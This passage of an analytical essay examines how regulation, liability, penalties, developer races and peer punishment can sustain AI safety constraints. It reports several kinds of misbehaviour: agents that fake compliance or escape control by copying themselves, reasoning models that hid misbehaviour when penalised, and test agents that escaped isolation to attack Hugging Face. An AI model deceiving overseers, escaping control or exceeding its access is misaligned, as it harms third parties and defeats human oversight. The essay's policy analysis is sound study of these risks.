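
### When five investigations are enough

If s is 0.05 and each defector's expected loss from fines is 0.03 of its fitness per period, s falls to 0.02, whatever the constrained share x is. The constrained share still falls, but it takes about 218 periods to go from 90% to 10%, instead of 86. An expected loss of 0.06 would lower s to −0.01, again at every x, and constrained agents would gain share.

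Suppose a regulator can audit five of 100 agents each period, and a defector it audits loses half its fitness for that period, a penalty of 0.5. If the regulator picks agents at random, each defector has a 5% chance of being audited and loses 0.025 on average, which halves s but doesn't change its sign.

Now suppose tips from the public let the regulator aim all five investigations at defectors. If there are D defectors, and D is at least five, each has a 5/D chance of an investigation, so

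s = 0.05 − 0.5 × 5/D = 0.05 − 2.5/D.

Defectors are worse off than constrained agents only when D, the number of defectors, is below 50. Constrained agents therefore gain share below that number and lose share above it, so the tipping point is one half. With ten defectors, each has an even chance of being investigated, but with 75 the chance falls to one in fifteen, which is too low to deter defection.

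The last column of the table shows a regulator whose capacity grows with the number of violations, at one investigation for every eight defectors.

| Defectors out of 100 | s with five random audits | s with five investigations of defectors | s with one investigation per eight defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | −0.200 | −0.0125 |
| 25 | 0.025 | −0.050 | −0.0125 |
| 50 | 0.025 | 0 | −0.0125 |
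| 75 | 0.025 | 0.017 | −0.0125 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.025 | −0.0125 |

If the regulator investigates a fraction k of defectors, s = 0.05 − 0.5k regardless of how many defectors there are, so the tipping point disappears. Whatever their share of the population, constrained agents gain if k is above 10% and lose if it is below. Keeping k just above 10% would take just over ten investigations per period if everyone defected, but only about one once defectors were down to ten.

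If the number of investigations is fixed, the threshold is a number of defectors, investigations × penalty / 0.05, that doesn't grow with the population. In a population of 1,000 agents, five investigations still hold back only 50 defectors, so the penalty works only if 95% of agents are already constrained. Companies can increase their number of agents tenfold much faster than a government can hire investigators.

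Compulsory audits avoid this problem if each developer pays for its own, because the number of audits then grows with the number of developers. However, an auditor who depends on the developer for next year's fee may be less thorough, and careful and careless developers both have to pay.

### Penalties that are too weak or too strong

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that a heavy fine with a low chance of detection can deter as well as a light fine with a high one. Raising the penalty therefore looks cheaper than hiring investigators, but Lo and Zhao found that overly strong penalties can reward fakery, which limits this approach.

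Lo and Zhao's model of penalties has four kinds of agent: self-directed agents, compliant agents, agents that fake compliance, and agents that escape by copying themselves outside the channels that people control. Inspectors misjudge self-directed and compliant agents with probability ε, and an agent that fails inspection loses a fraction π of its copies. In their example, ε is 10%. Compared with the growth of an unconstrained agent that faces no penalties, compliance lowers growth by 10% (the alignment tax, c), faking compliance lowers it by 15%, and escaping lowers it by 20%, before any penalties.

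| Type | Growth | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.3 | Penalty 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 1 − (1 − ε)π | **0.910** | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliant | (1 − c)(1 − επ) | 0.891 | **0.873** | 0.819 |
| Faking compliance | 1 − 0.15 | 0.850 | 0.850 | **0.850** |
| Escaping control | 1 − 0.20 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

Compliance prevails only when the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556. A smaller penalty doesn't offset the cost of complying. With a larger one, compliant agents lose too much when inspectors misjudge them, while agents that fake compliance never pay it.

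Better inspection widens this range. By Lo and Zhao's formulas, if inspectors were wrong 5% of the time, no penalty would be too strong. At 20%, the range would shrink to between 0.16 and 0.28. If faking cost only 11%, barely more than complying, no penalty would work. Their model exaggerates the danger by assuming that fakers always pass inspection, but faking does happen. In an experiment they cite, researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and under strong pressure the models hid it instead of stopping.

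A regulator short of staff can't rely on larger penalties alone. More accurate inspection would catch more defectors and also make larger penalties safe to use.

### When victims can sue

Under liability law, the people an agent harms can claim compensation from whoever is responsible. Twice as many defectors harm roughly twice as many people who could sue, so liability acts more like enforcement capacity that grows with violations than like a fixed number of investigators. Deterrence then doesn't weaken as defection spreads, at least until the courts are too full to hear the cases.

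How far liability lowers s depends on λ, the share of the harm to others that a defector has to pay for. The hosting company described earlier has an agent that could help with cyberattacks that each cost the victim $2 million. The company breaks even on a rule against such help when λ is 25%, which is the case if half of the victims can trace the attack to the company's agent and half of those win full damages. If the company has only $1 million to pay with, λ falls to 12.5% and the company does better without the rule.

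Steven Shavell, a legal economist, called this last difficulty *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to avoid it, because others bear any loss beyond its assets. Liability also works poorly for small harms spread over many people. A flattering chatbot that costs ten million users $5 each does $50 million of damage, but hardly anyone will sue over $5. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argued that regulation has the advantage when injurers can't pay or are likely to escape suit.

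Insurance can make liability affect developers before any harm occurs. If an insurer expects $2 million a year in claims from a careless developer and $500,000 from a careful one, carelessness adds $1.5 million a year to a developer's premiums. The insurer also has a reason to inspect its customers and can fund the inspections from premiums. If it can't tell the two developers apart, it charges both the same premium and s doesn't change.

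Anthropic warned in a November 2026 filing for its share offering that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry could underwrite. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the filing.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases to cover the risk of a catastrophe so large that nobody could collect damages afterward. Suppose an accident does $1 million of harm, and the same conduct is expected to cause one $100 billion disaster for every 10,000 such accidents. That is $10 million of expected harm per accident, so the developer would pay $11 million in total. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for reckless or malicious conduct,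 so the proposal would require a change in the law, and judges would have to estimate probabilities that experts dispute.

### What the statutes can charge

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) is the state's main statute on advanced AI. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, report serious incidents within 15 days, and avoid materially false statements about those risks. The penalty for breaking these rules depends on severity but cannot exceed $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

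The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* shows how much the state's approach changed after the governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required annual independent audits and set penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue and a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train, the maximum fines compare as follows.

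| Rule | Maximum fine | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 0.005% |
| SB 53, earlier version | $10 million | 0.05% |
| SB 1047, first violation (vetoed) | $100 million | 0.5% |
| SB 1047, later violation (vetoed) | $300 million | 1.5% |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | $600 million | 3% |

If dropping a constraint were worth 5% of revenue, or $1 billion a year, it would take 1,000 maximum fines a year under SB 53 to cancel the gain. The European maximum fine, imposed every year, would still leave $400 million of that gain.

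Enforcement of SB 53 also depends on California's Attorney General, who alone can sue for its penalties. Outsiders can complain about violations, but they can't collect penalties. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law with a new model in February 2026, and that OpenAI disputed the accusation.

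The statute may favour developers that promise little, because each large developer writes its own safety plan and can face a penalty for failing to follow it. A developer has more ways to break a detailed, demanding plan than a vague one. The statute limits this effect by setting topics that every plan must cover, but it leaves developers much of the choice about how strict to be.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will also make it easier for consumers to sue over products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person has to show that the software was defective but not that its maker was negligent. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or its causal role when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This raises λ for physical injury, recognised psychological harm,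 and damage to personal property or data. Companies can't claim under the directive, so it would not help a business whose computers an AI agent had broken into.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Such a break-in happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing experimental models in an environment it believed was isolated, but the agents reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to Lo and Zhao. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company days later.

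Customers could hardly have selected against this behaviour, because the agents were not on sale and the people they harmed were not OpenAI's customers. The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes or omits safeguards when it experiments with its models, but includes them in the versions it sells. If that is right, a developer can look safety-constrained to every buyer and still save money by running internal experiments without safeguards.

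SB 53 does not clearly cover a break-in that hurts nobody. Under its definition of a critical safety incident, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Such a break-in would probably have to qualify under a different clause, about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls and thereby show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

California instead sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to make the company change its practices and surrender any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack.

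Making a developer surrender its profits can't deter defection by itself unless detection is certain. If a shortcut earns $100 million and the state catches one shortcut in four, a developer that takes it expects to keep $75 million. To remove the incentive, the state would have to take $400 million each time it caught one. The civil penalties that California also seeks could supply the other $300 million. The unfair-competition law sets them at up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. It might count one misleading safety statement as a single violation, or as one for each of a million customers, which would allow up to $2.5 billion.

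OpenAI has so far paid no penalty in this case. The investigation also shows how scarce enforcement capacity is, since a company that resists one investigation leaves the state with fewer people for others. The state announced a formal inquiry in August and served a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). It sued almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, with eight lawyers named on the complaint besides the Attorney General. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages, and that it has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

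A developer that harms people in many states can face many attorneys general at once, so enforcement capacity in the United States can grow beyond one state's staff. Boone counts at least eight states that were already suing OpenAI over harm to children and other users. Florida's case, filed on 1 June, seeks damages, surrendered profits and up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026).

### Character.AI's lawsuits and bankruptcy

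The lawsuits against Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company, are the best evidence that litigation can change a developer's conduct. Megan Garcia sued the company in 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and other families later filed their own suits. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) reports that the company later added messages directing users to mental-health resources and stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In early 2026, Character.AI agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's.

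A company that chose features only by popularity would be unlikely to ban such conversations, so the lawsuits probably helped make the ban worthwhile. But the ban can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone, because senators were also investigating companion apps at the time, and the company had hired a new chief executive partly to improve its reputation for safety.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In a court document quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts more weight on development costs and reports debts of over $50 million. Character.AI also had to compete with ChatGPT and Gemini, whose owners are far richer. It might have failed without any lawsuits,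 and these accounts don't show how much the suits hastened its failure.

The bankruptcy also shows the limits of liability. The company had between $50 million and $100 million in assets, which any family with an unsettled claim must now share with lenders and suppliers. Character.AI announced in early December that a buyer had won an auction for its platform with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running. The developer may therefore disappear while its chatbots remain in the population of agents. The new owner, who has seen what the lawsuits cost, will decide whether to keep the restrictions on young users.

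### When the state burdens a careful developer

Government action can also raise s. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the episode. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

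A customer who had to spend those 19 days on an older model that cost 25% more for the same work would pay an extra 19/365 × 25%, or 1.3% of a year's spending, under the earlier formula for delay. That is more than a third of the 3.6% tax estimated for an ordinary customer, and none of it came from Anthropic's own safety rules. If a government restricts models because they are capable, a careful developer at the frontier bears the same burden as a careless one, and a heavier burden than a careless developer slightly behind. Private suits can also make caution costly. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust case that treats several developers' support for slowing down as an illegal agreement.

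The broadest case so far treats careful and careless developers alike. On 12 November, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The groups argue that none of the companies can reliably control what it builds. If so, differences between their safety rules matter little.

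The suit has not yet changed what any of the five may do, and all of them bear legal costs from it. If the groups won, the order would not favor any of the five over the others, but it would remove their reason to race one another with new models. Developers outside the case could continue, including the Chinese companies that make the best openly available models. The effect on constrained agents' market share would depend on how quickly those developers caught up and whether other governments restrained them too.

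## Races between developers and the effect of sanctions

A developer that slows down for safety risks falling behind its rivals, and this fear can make all of them less careful. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a model of such a race, in which unsafe developers move faster but may lose everything in an accident. Researchers can use the model to work out when sanctions would leave the developers themselves better off.

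### The rules of the race

Two developers compete to finish a project that takes W rounds of safe work. In each round, a safe developer pays a cost c for its precautions, while an unsafe one skips them and works v times as fast. Each round, they also split a benefit b, such as revenue from their existing products, in proportion to their speeds.

| Payoff per round | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
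|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | b/2 − c | b/(v + 1) − c |
| Unsafe developer | vb/(v + 1) | b/2 |

Han and colleagues mostly use b = 4, c = 1 and v = 1.5. With these values, a safe developer earns 1 per round against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer earns 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one. In the full model, others may also discover that a developer is unsafe, in which case it earns nothing that round.

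The first developer to finish wins a prize, B, and developers that finish together split it. A developer that is always unsafe needs only W/v rounds, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses all its earnings. Without detection, the average payoffs per round are as follows.

| Average over the race | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | B/(2W) + b/2 − c | b/(v + 1) − c |
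| Always unsafe | (1 − p)[vB/W + vb/(v + 1)] | (1 − p)[vB/(2W) + b/2] |

Strategies spread by imitation in a population of, say, 100 developers. A developer with payoff f compares itself with another whose payoff is g, and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(g − f))). The probability is one half when the payoffs are equal, and the larger β is, the more reliably developers copy whoever earns more. Occasionally, a developer tries a strategy at random.

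### When safety pays and when it spreads

In a short race with a large prize, b and c hardly matter. With B = 10,000 and W = 100, the prize is worth 100 per round, compared with a benefit of 4. Leaving out the small terms and dividing the rest by B/(2W) gives a simpler table.

| Short race, large prize | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 2v(1 − p) | v(1 − p) |

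Each developer earns 1 if everyone is safe and v(1 − p) if everyone is unsafe, so safety is better for developers as a group when p > 1 − 1/v.

Han and colleagues determine which strategy spreads by comparing how likely a single safe developer is to take over an unsafe population with how likely the reverse is. In a large population, the safe developer's takeover is more likely if the safe row of the table adds up to more than the unsafe row. This condition simplifies to 1 > 3v(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3v).

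At v = 1.5, the two boundaries are about 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, unsafe development spreads and also pays developers better on average. Above 0.78, safe development spreads and pays better on average. Between the two, developers would earn more if all of them were safe, but imitation favours unsafe development, so sanctions are useful in this range.

The second boundary is the risk at which the tipping point, the share of safe developers above which that share grows, is one half. When a share x of developers is safe, a safe developer earns x on average and an unsafe one earns v(1 − p)(1 + x). At a risk of 0.75, safe developers gain share only if they already make up more than 60% of the population. At 0.9, they need about 18%. Below a risk of 1 − 1/(2v), or 0.67, they lose share however common they are. A temporary sanction could therefore have a lasting effect at a risk of 0.75, but at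 0.5 unsafe development would return once the sanction ended.

A sanction in a short race also has to threaten the prize. Taking away one round's earnings makes almost no difference, so regulators who can impose only small fines would have little effect. If a regulator could instead disqualify unsafe winners, at a risk of 0.6 it would have to disqualify more than 44% of them before imitation favoured safety by the criterion above. If all developers were already safe, disqualifying 17% would be enough to keep them so.

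With more developers, the upper boundary rises, because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the others. For N developers it is

1 − 1/(N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) × v),

which is 0.94 for five developers at v = 1.5. The lower boundary stays at 0.33.

These boundaries count only harm to the developers. Han and colleagues examined setbacks that also hurt the rival, but this changed little in a short race, because a safe developer that has lost the prize has little left to lose. Harm to the public has a much larger effect. If a setback causes outsiders h times the developer's loss, safety is better overall when p > (1 − 1/v)/(1 + h). With h = 1, the lower boundary falls from 0.33 to 0.17, and with h = 9 it falls to 0.03. The upper boundary doesn't move, because developers don't bear the extra loss. Sanctions are therefore useful over a much wider range of risks.

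Long races are different because the prize is too remote to matter. With the same values of b, c and v and no detection, safety gives developers a higher average payoff only if the risk exceeds 0.5. But the strategy of starting safe and then copying the rival's last move can spread once the risk exceeds 0.25. When the risk is between 0.25 and 0.5, developers are more cautious than is profitable for them, and Han and colleagues would encourage risk-taking. The copying strategy doesn't help in a short race, because a developer using it has already fallen behind by the time it responds to an unsafe rival.

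### Punishment, rewards and pledges

Developers might also punish one another. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds safe developers that slow down unsafe rivals, for example by reporting them to the authorities, but lose some speed too. If both lose the same amount of speed, δ, and the race has many rounds, punishers prevail over unsafe developers when p is above roughly 1 − 1/(3v − 2δ). At v = 1.5, a δ of 0.75 lowers this boundary from 0.78 to 0.67. If δ is 1.5, enough to stop an unsafe rival completely, the boundary falls to 0.33 and the whole middle region becomes safe.

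Punishment can also be too effective. If it does the punisher little harm and slows the rival a lot, punishers win races and displace unsafe developers even when the risk is low. At a risk of 0.2, unsafe developers would earn 1.2 each on average and safe ones 1, so developers would earn a sixth less if all of them were safe. Whether the public would also be worse off depends on who bears the risk.

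Rewards avoid this problem. A rewarding developer speeds up safe rivals, perhaps by sharing knowledge or staff, at some cost to its own speed. It can prevail over unsafe developers when

p > 1 − (1 + speed given − speed lost)/(3v).

If it gives 3 and loses 1.5, the boundary at v = 1.5 falls to 0.44. Rewarders make it easier for safe developers to replace unsafe ones, but they stay rare because safe developers that accept help without giving any do even better. In the simulations, rewards reduced unsafe development more than punishment only when they slowed the giver a lot and sped up the recipient by much more. They never suppressed profitable risk-taking when the risk was low. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishment when the danger is clearly high, as with new aircraft.

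A regulator can also limit sanctions to developers that break a promise. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model two developers who can pledge to be safe before the race starts. The pledge takes effect only if both agree. The other developer or an institution then punishes anyone who breaks it, while developers who refuse to pledge may take risks freely.

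This works because the most successful pledgers are safe only with a partner who has also pledged. In the simplified table, two developers that keep a pledge earn 1 each, while two without a pledge race unsafely and earn v(1 − p) each. If we ignore the cost of arranging the pledge and assume that punishment deters cheats, developers earn more by pledging when v(1 − p) is below 1, which is also when safety is better for them as a group. Pledges succeed where copying fails because each developer learns its rival's intentions before it can fall behind.

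The simulations largely support this. Unsafe developers that refused to pledge dominated at low risk, and safe developers dominated at medium and high risk. But when punishing a developer for breaking its pledge slowed the punisher as much as the offender, some developers pledged and cheated anyway. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares the policies. Sanctioning all unsafe developers also reduces risk-taking in the low-risk region, whereas sanctioning broken pledges leaves it mostly unchanged.

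Letting developers refuse to pledge is harder to defend when outsiders bear part of the risk. If a setback harms outsiders as much as it harms the developer, safety is better overall at any risk above 0.17, but developers have no reason to pledge until the risk reaches 0.33. A rule that applied to everyone could secure safety between those two levels, where a voluntary scheme would not.

### When some developers have more rivals than others

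In the models described so far, every developer competes with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates developers that compete only with those they are connected to. Arranging the developers on a grid, with four rivals each, barely changed the results. When a few developers had many connections and most had few, unsafe development became much less common in both short and long races. The effect was stronger when a developer's rivals also tended to compete with one another.

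A regulator might therefore influence a whole industry by focusing on its best-connected firms. This is more encouraging for a market with many small companies than for the few frontier laboratories. Those laboratories all compete with one another, so the model with several fully connected developers probably describes them better.

### What people did in an experimental race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports how people behaved in a similar race. The researchers recruited participants online, paired them and asked each to act for a company. In every round, each participant chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The payoffs per round were 1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2, as in the original model.

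Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after every later round. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of their choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a cap. With a 60% cap, a winner who had been unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing those earnings.

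The researchers preregistered two main predictions: that people would act more safely under a 90% cap than under a 60% cap, and that their attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict how they played. The data supported neither prediction. After seeing that people often acted unsafely at the start, the researchers added a third group with a 10% cap. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round onwards.

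| Cap on risk | Participants | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

People with the 10% cap were unsafe significantly more often than the others in a simple comparison, but the group differences were not statistically significant in regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitudes to risk. The researchers recruited the groups at different times, and 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group.

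In one exploratory regression, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had been unsafe in the previous round. In the analysis planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more unsafe than others throughout, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The lower figure may understate how much people respond to each other, since early reactions could have made some pairs less safe.

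The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safely, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26% in the fullest regression, a barely significant effect. When a player had just chosen unsafely and the rival safely, a bigger lead was associated with slightly higher odds of another unsafe choice. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much safer people would have been without competition.

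Fernández Domingos and Han then built an evolutionary model with four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. Two always-safe players earn an average of 59 units each, and two always-unsafe players earn an average of 68 × (1 − cap). Mutual safety therefore earns more once the cap exceeds about 13%. This threshold is lower than the 33% in the original model because unsafe players don't finish the experimental race any sooner.

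Always playing safe is never an equilibrium, because a player that starts unsafe and then copies its opponent gains half a step in the first round, plays safe after that, and wins with almost no risk. At caps of 10% and 60%, the stable outcome is nearly constant unsafe play. At a cap of 90%, the stable outcome is to start safe and then copy the opponent.

That last result depends on the rule that only winners can have a setback. Against an unsafe rival, the copier that starts safe stays half a step behind and collects about 16.6 units without risk, while two unsafe players expect only 6.8 each. A real laboratory in second place could still have an accident. The model also fits the data only if players' behaviour is highly random. When players reliably copy whoever earns more, it predicts almost no unsafe play at a 90% cap, but participants were unsafe more than half the time. The model is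 most useful for showing how much the first move matters when people copy each other, which is also the reason to make pledges before a race begins.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Leading developers have written similar conditions into their safety policies. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

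In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the document because its models were reaching or approaching the document's critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It was evidently willing to slow down without waiting for its rivals.

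Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, too, the company's adoption of its own protocols could depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Anthropic made the largest change in 2026. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The version of 24 February 2026 replaced this approach. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer.

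Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also includes commitments to follow the recommendations when Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. The recommendations can be much stricter than the company's own plans. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers protect against even well-funded attackers. For itself, it promises protections at least as strong as those it already uses for a less severe threat. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

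OpenAI's clause resembles the race model's strategy of starting safe and then copying the rival, although the clause's last condition should stop OpenAI from becoming as careless as its rival. Anthropic's conditional commitments are closer to a pledge that takes effect only if others join. In the model, such a pledge needs a punishment for developers that break it. California's SB 53 provides a weak one, since large developers can be penalised for breaking their own published plans. But a developer that relaxes its safeguards under a published exception has arguably kept to its plan.

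Conditional promises also require developers to judge one another correctly. Participants in the experiment saw exactly what their rivals had done, but developers see little of one another's internal testing. Suppose each of five developers assesses its four rivals once a year, and each assessment has an independent 5% chance of wrongly finding a safe rival unsafe. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is then about 64%. If developers relaxed their safeguards after every alarm, a mistake could start the decline that the promises were meant to prevent. OpenAI guards against this by requiring itself to confirm the change in risk first, but it would need reliable information about its rivals to confirm it.

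## Punishment of defectors by other agents and firms

Developers and agents that keep a safety constraint can punish defectors directly by refusing to trade with them, reporting them, or using their own resources to harm them. This needs no regulator, but agents that punish do worse than those that leave punishment to others, because punishing means giving up trade or resources.

### What it costs to punish

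In *The Evolution of Altruistic Punishment* (2003), Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson modelled this problem in human groups with three types of people. Contributors give up some of their own payoff to help the group, defectors don't, and punishers give up some of theirs both to help the group and to punish defectors.

Suppose contributing lowers an agent's payoff by 0.2. A defector loses 0.8 times the fraction of others who punish it, and a punisher loses 0.2 times the fraction of others who defect. Everyone shares the benefits equally, so payoffs differ only by these losses.

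| Type | Cost |
|---|---|
| Defector | 0.8 × share of punishers |
| Contributor | 0.2 |
| Punisher | 0.2 + 0.2 × share of defectors |

In a population of punishers and defectors, punishers do better than defectors only when they make up more than 40% of the population. If 99% are punishers, each punisher loses 0.202 and each defector loses 0.792. If 1% are punishers, each punisher loses 0.398 and each defector loses only 0.008. Punishment can therefore protect cooperation once it is common, but a few punishers among many defectors are at a large disadvantage.

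Contributors who leave punishment to others, whom economists call second-order free riders, undermine punishment. They do slightly better than punishers as long as any defectors remain, because punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff. When the defectors are gone, the two types do equally well, and contributors can become more common by chance. Once punishers fall below 25%, a defector loses less from punishment than the 0.2 it saves by defecting, so defection becomes advantageous again.

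The advantage of free riding on punishment is small, however. Contributing lowers an individual's payoff by 0.2 no matter how rare defectors are, but the loss from punishing shrinks towards zero as defectors become rarer. A weak force can therefore keep punishers common, and in the 2003 model that force is competition between groups. When two groups come into conflict, the one with fewer defectors is more likely to defeat and replace the other, and groups with more punishers tend to have fewer defectors.

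Coordination can help punishers while they are rare. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles model people who punish only if enough others will join in, so a lone punisher loses little. Similarly, in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Baum and Richerson (2025) observed that punishment in groups of ten students worked better the more students chose it. Successive groups got better at coordinating. In one experiment, this was because each group heard written advice from the previous one.

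### Farms that choose their partners

Competition between groups does less to sustain a constraint that benefits people instead of the agents that follow it. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) asks whether AI agents could still restrain one another if humans had lost all control over them.

In Chassang's farming game, half of the farms grow barley and half grow hops, and beer requires both. Each period, every barley farm meets a random hops farm. If both agree to trade, each gets one unit of beer; otherwise, neither gets any. Each farm gives a share g of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion. Some farms then die, and farms that invested more are more likely to take over the vacant places, where they install their own rules.

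Altruists, which share with humans and trade with everyone, soon disappear. If they give away half of their beer while selfish agents invest all of theirs, the selection coefficient, s, is 0.5 regardless of the altruists' share of the population.

Enforcers also share, but they refuse to trade with agents that don't. This keeps selfish agents out for a while, but no agent checks whether its partners enforce the rule. Altruists do as well as enforcers when there are no selfish agents, and better when there are some, because altruists can trade with selfish agents too. This makes altruists second-order free riders. At g = 0.5, selfish agents can invade once altruists make up more than half of the population.

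Enforcers could also refuse to trade with altruists, but then nobody would check whether they follow that rule. However long the chain of rules, an agent can drop the last one without losing a partner. Nothing then enforces the rule before it, so agents can drop that one too, and so on back to sharing itself. Chassang proves that no finite chain is evolutionarily stable, meaning that the population doesn't reliably recover when a few agents with different rules appear, whereas a population of selfish agents does.

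A recursive rule avoids this by applying to itself. Norm enforcers share with humans, and they trade only with agents that have the same rules, including this rule about trade. An agent that drops any of the rules loses its trading partners.

Let x be the share of norm enforcers in a population where everyone else is selfish. Norm enforcers trade only with each other, so each gets x units of beer on average and invests (1 − g)x. Selfish agents would trade with anyone, but only other selfish agents accept them, so each gets and invests 1 − x. Norm enforcers gain share when

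(1 − g)x > 1 − x, or x > 1/(2 − g).

The selfish share of the population must therefore stay below (1 − g)/(2 − g), which is one third at g = 0.5. If g were 3.6%, the tax estimated earlier for an ordinary customer, the limit would be 49%. Exclusion also reduces output. When a third of the agents are selfish, four ninths of all meetings produce no beer.

### The effect of repeated mutation

At g = 0.5, selfish agents start to outcompete norm enforcers once they make up a third of the population, but norm enforcers need two thirds to regain the advantage. In a finite population, random fluctuations sometimes push a type past its tipping point, and this is more likely when the tipping point is closer.

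Chassang calculates the probabilities for N farms when one dies at a time. A single selfish agent takes over a population of norm enforcers with probability

1/(2 − g)^(N−1),

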